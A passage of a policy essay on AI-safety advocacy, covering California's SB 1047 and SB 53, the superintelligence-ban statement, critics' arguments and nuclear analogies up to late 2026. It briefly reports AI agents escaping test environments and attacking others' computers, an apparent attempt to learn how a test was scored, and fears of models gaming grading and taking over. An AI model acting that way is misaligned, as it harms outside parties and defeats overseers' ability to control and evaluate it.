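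In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published in reply the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks from technology have usually come from the people who control it. They were wary of "Prometheans" who wanted both to profit from bringing people fire and to "be trusted as the firefighters". They argued that company leaders who really believed their current or next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. If those leaders thought the danger was distant, inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies should come first.

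A third possibility is that the danger is some years away and preparing for it takes that long. The critics also expected runaway AI to need a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. That now looks much less safe to assume, since companies have made a lot of progress with recognisable descendants of their 2023 methods. The critics' point about control has held up better. The signatories who ran companies kept developing AI, and in 2026 the White House let those companies hire their own auditors. Lazar and colleagues also asked whether a democratic majority supported creating such systems at all, a question the advocates had rarely raised.

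### California's Senate Bill 1047

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

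OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Some academics feared that it would discourage companies from releasing models that others could study and adapt. Polls conducted for the bill's supporters found large majorities in favour, while a poll conducted for the state Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more voters against it than for it. The pollsters described the bill very differently, which suggests that few people had a settled opinion.

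California's legislature comfortably passed Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Like the atomic scientists in 1950, the advocates had lost to an elected official who was free to reject their advice, but they tried again and got part of what they wanted.

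In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, which had supported the milder law, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is an industry's bending of regulation to its own advantage. Sacks argued that the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. These claims don't fit California's record well, because most of the largest companies fought Senate Bill 1047, and the stricter duties in the 2025 law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. But Sacks was right that a company that helps write the rules for its own industry deserves suspicion, and the leak of a bill in 2026 gave people a better reason to be suspicious.

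### "Strong public buy-in"

The same month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time with Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

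The second condition is a remarkable change from Yudkowsky's early plan, since the public could now refuse a superintelligence that the experts thought safe. But nobody has defined buy-in, said who would measure it, or settled whether one country's public could consent for the rest. The statement also requires public support before anyone builds superintelligence but not before governments ban it. This asymmetry is defensible, since a surgeon likewise needs a patient's consent to operate but not to refrain from operating.

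Some signatories may take the condition less literally than others. In the discussion of Dai's essay, one of them wrote that no one should build AGI, but that he might well tell a team that really had a safe design to go ahead if someone else was about to build an unsafe one, despite the concentration of power and the world's distrust. Dai pointed out that this seemed to contradict the statement. The signatory had evidently kept the old plan as an exception for emergencies, and vanguards generally believe they are facing an emergency.

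### Restriction, resilience and the nuclear precedent

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there is an emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. Factories took nearly forty years to get much benefit from electric power because their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

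Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to restriction. They want society to strengthen its defences against many kinds of harm and reduce its uncertainty about AI. They argue that drastic controls would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly because they would concentrate it in a few hands. This is a good argument against acting on the most alarming forecast alone, but it depends on the risks coming mainly from using AI rather than developing it. The break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, so slow adoption could not have prevented them. The response to Claude Mythos Preview supports both sides. Giving defenders the model first was a way of building resilience, but it worked only because Anthropic restricted everyone else's access.

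Restricting AI requires a chokepoint, and many researchers have looked for one in the history of nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history, covering the technology's early years, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Only a few companies can make advanced computer chips, so a common proposal is to control them as governments control uranium and plutonium. The comparison is limited because chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. A thief can also copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, without needing the chips that trained it.

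Several works adapt ideas from the Cold War. One proposes a form of deterrence in which each power could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence. Another models an AI race and finds that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Many authors discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, but most stress that the model is a poor fit for software that changes quickly and is easy to hide.

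Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison supplies concepts and warnings and makes bold proposals respectable. This may be too generous, since it is hard to see what would count against the analogy if a failed parallel also counts as a lesson. She also selected works that drew recommendations from nuclear history, so her review cannot show whether biology or cryptography would be a better guide.

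### The record by late 2026

Some of the advocates' warnings came true. Competition made companies less willing to pause, and AI agents got out of test environments and attacked other people's computers. The advocates were wrong about other things, including who would build advanced AI and how soon. Those at MIRI also misjudged how ordinary people would react.

Nobody has yet been able to test the central warning, that AI will take control from human beings. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The attack on Hugging Face, apparently an attempt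 to learn how a test was scored, is consistent with this fear. But a takeover would go far beyond cheating on a test, and people disagree about whether one leads to the other.

Christiano's forecast at least has a date, but three years without the predicted event would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose he meant a 30% chance and a sceptic would say 1%. An observer who gave the two views equal weight in 2026 should still give Christiano's a weight of about 41% in late 2029 if nothing has happened.

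The public shares some of the advocates' unease. Most adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll with that title (October 2026). But people can want slower development without fearing extinction. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These issues are much closer to the concerns of Lazar and colleagues than to MIRI's. If voters do support strict rules, many will do so for reasons that the early advocates thought secondary.

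The advocates also opposed Anthropic, a company many of them had trusted, over a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hardest to prove while there is still time to prevent the catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

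In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that pro-safety groups did well in the midterm elections and the AI industry's groups did poorly, although AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer thought this made strong AI legislation much more likely, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature.
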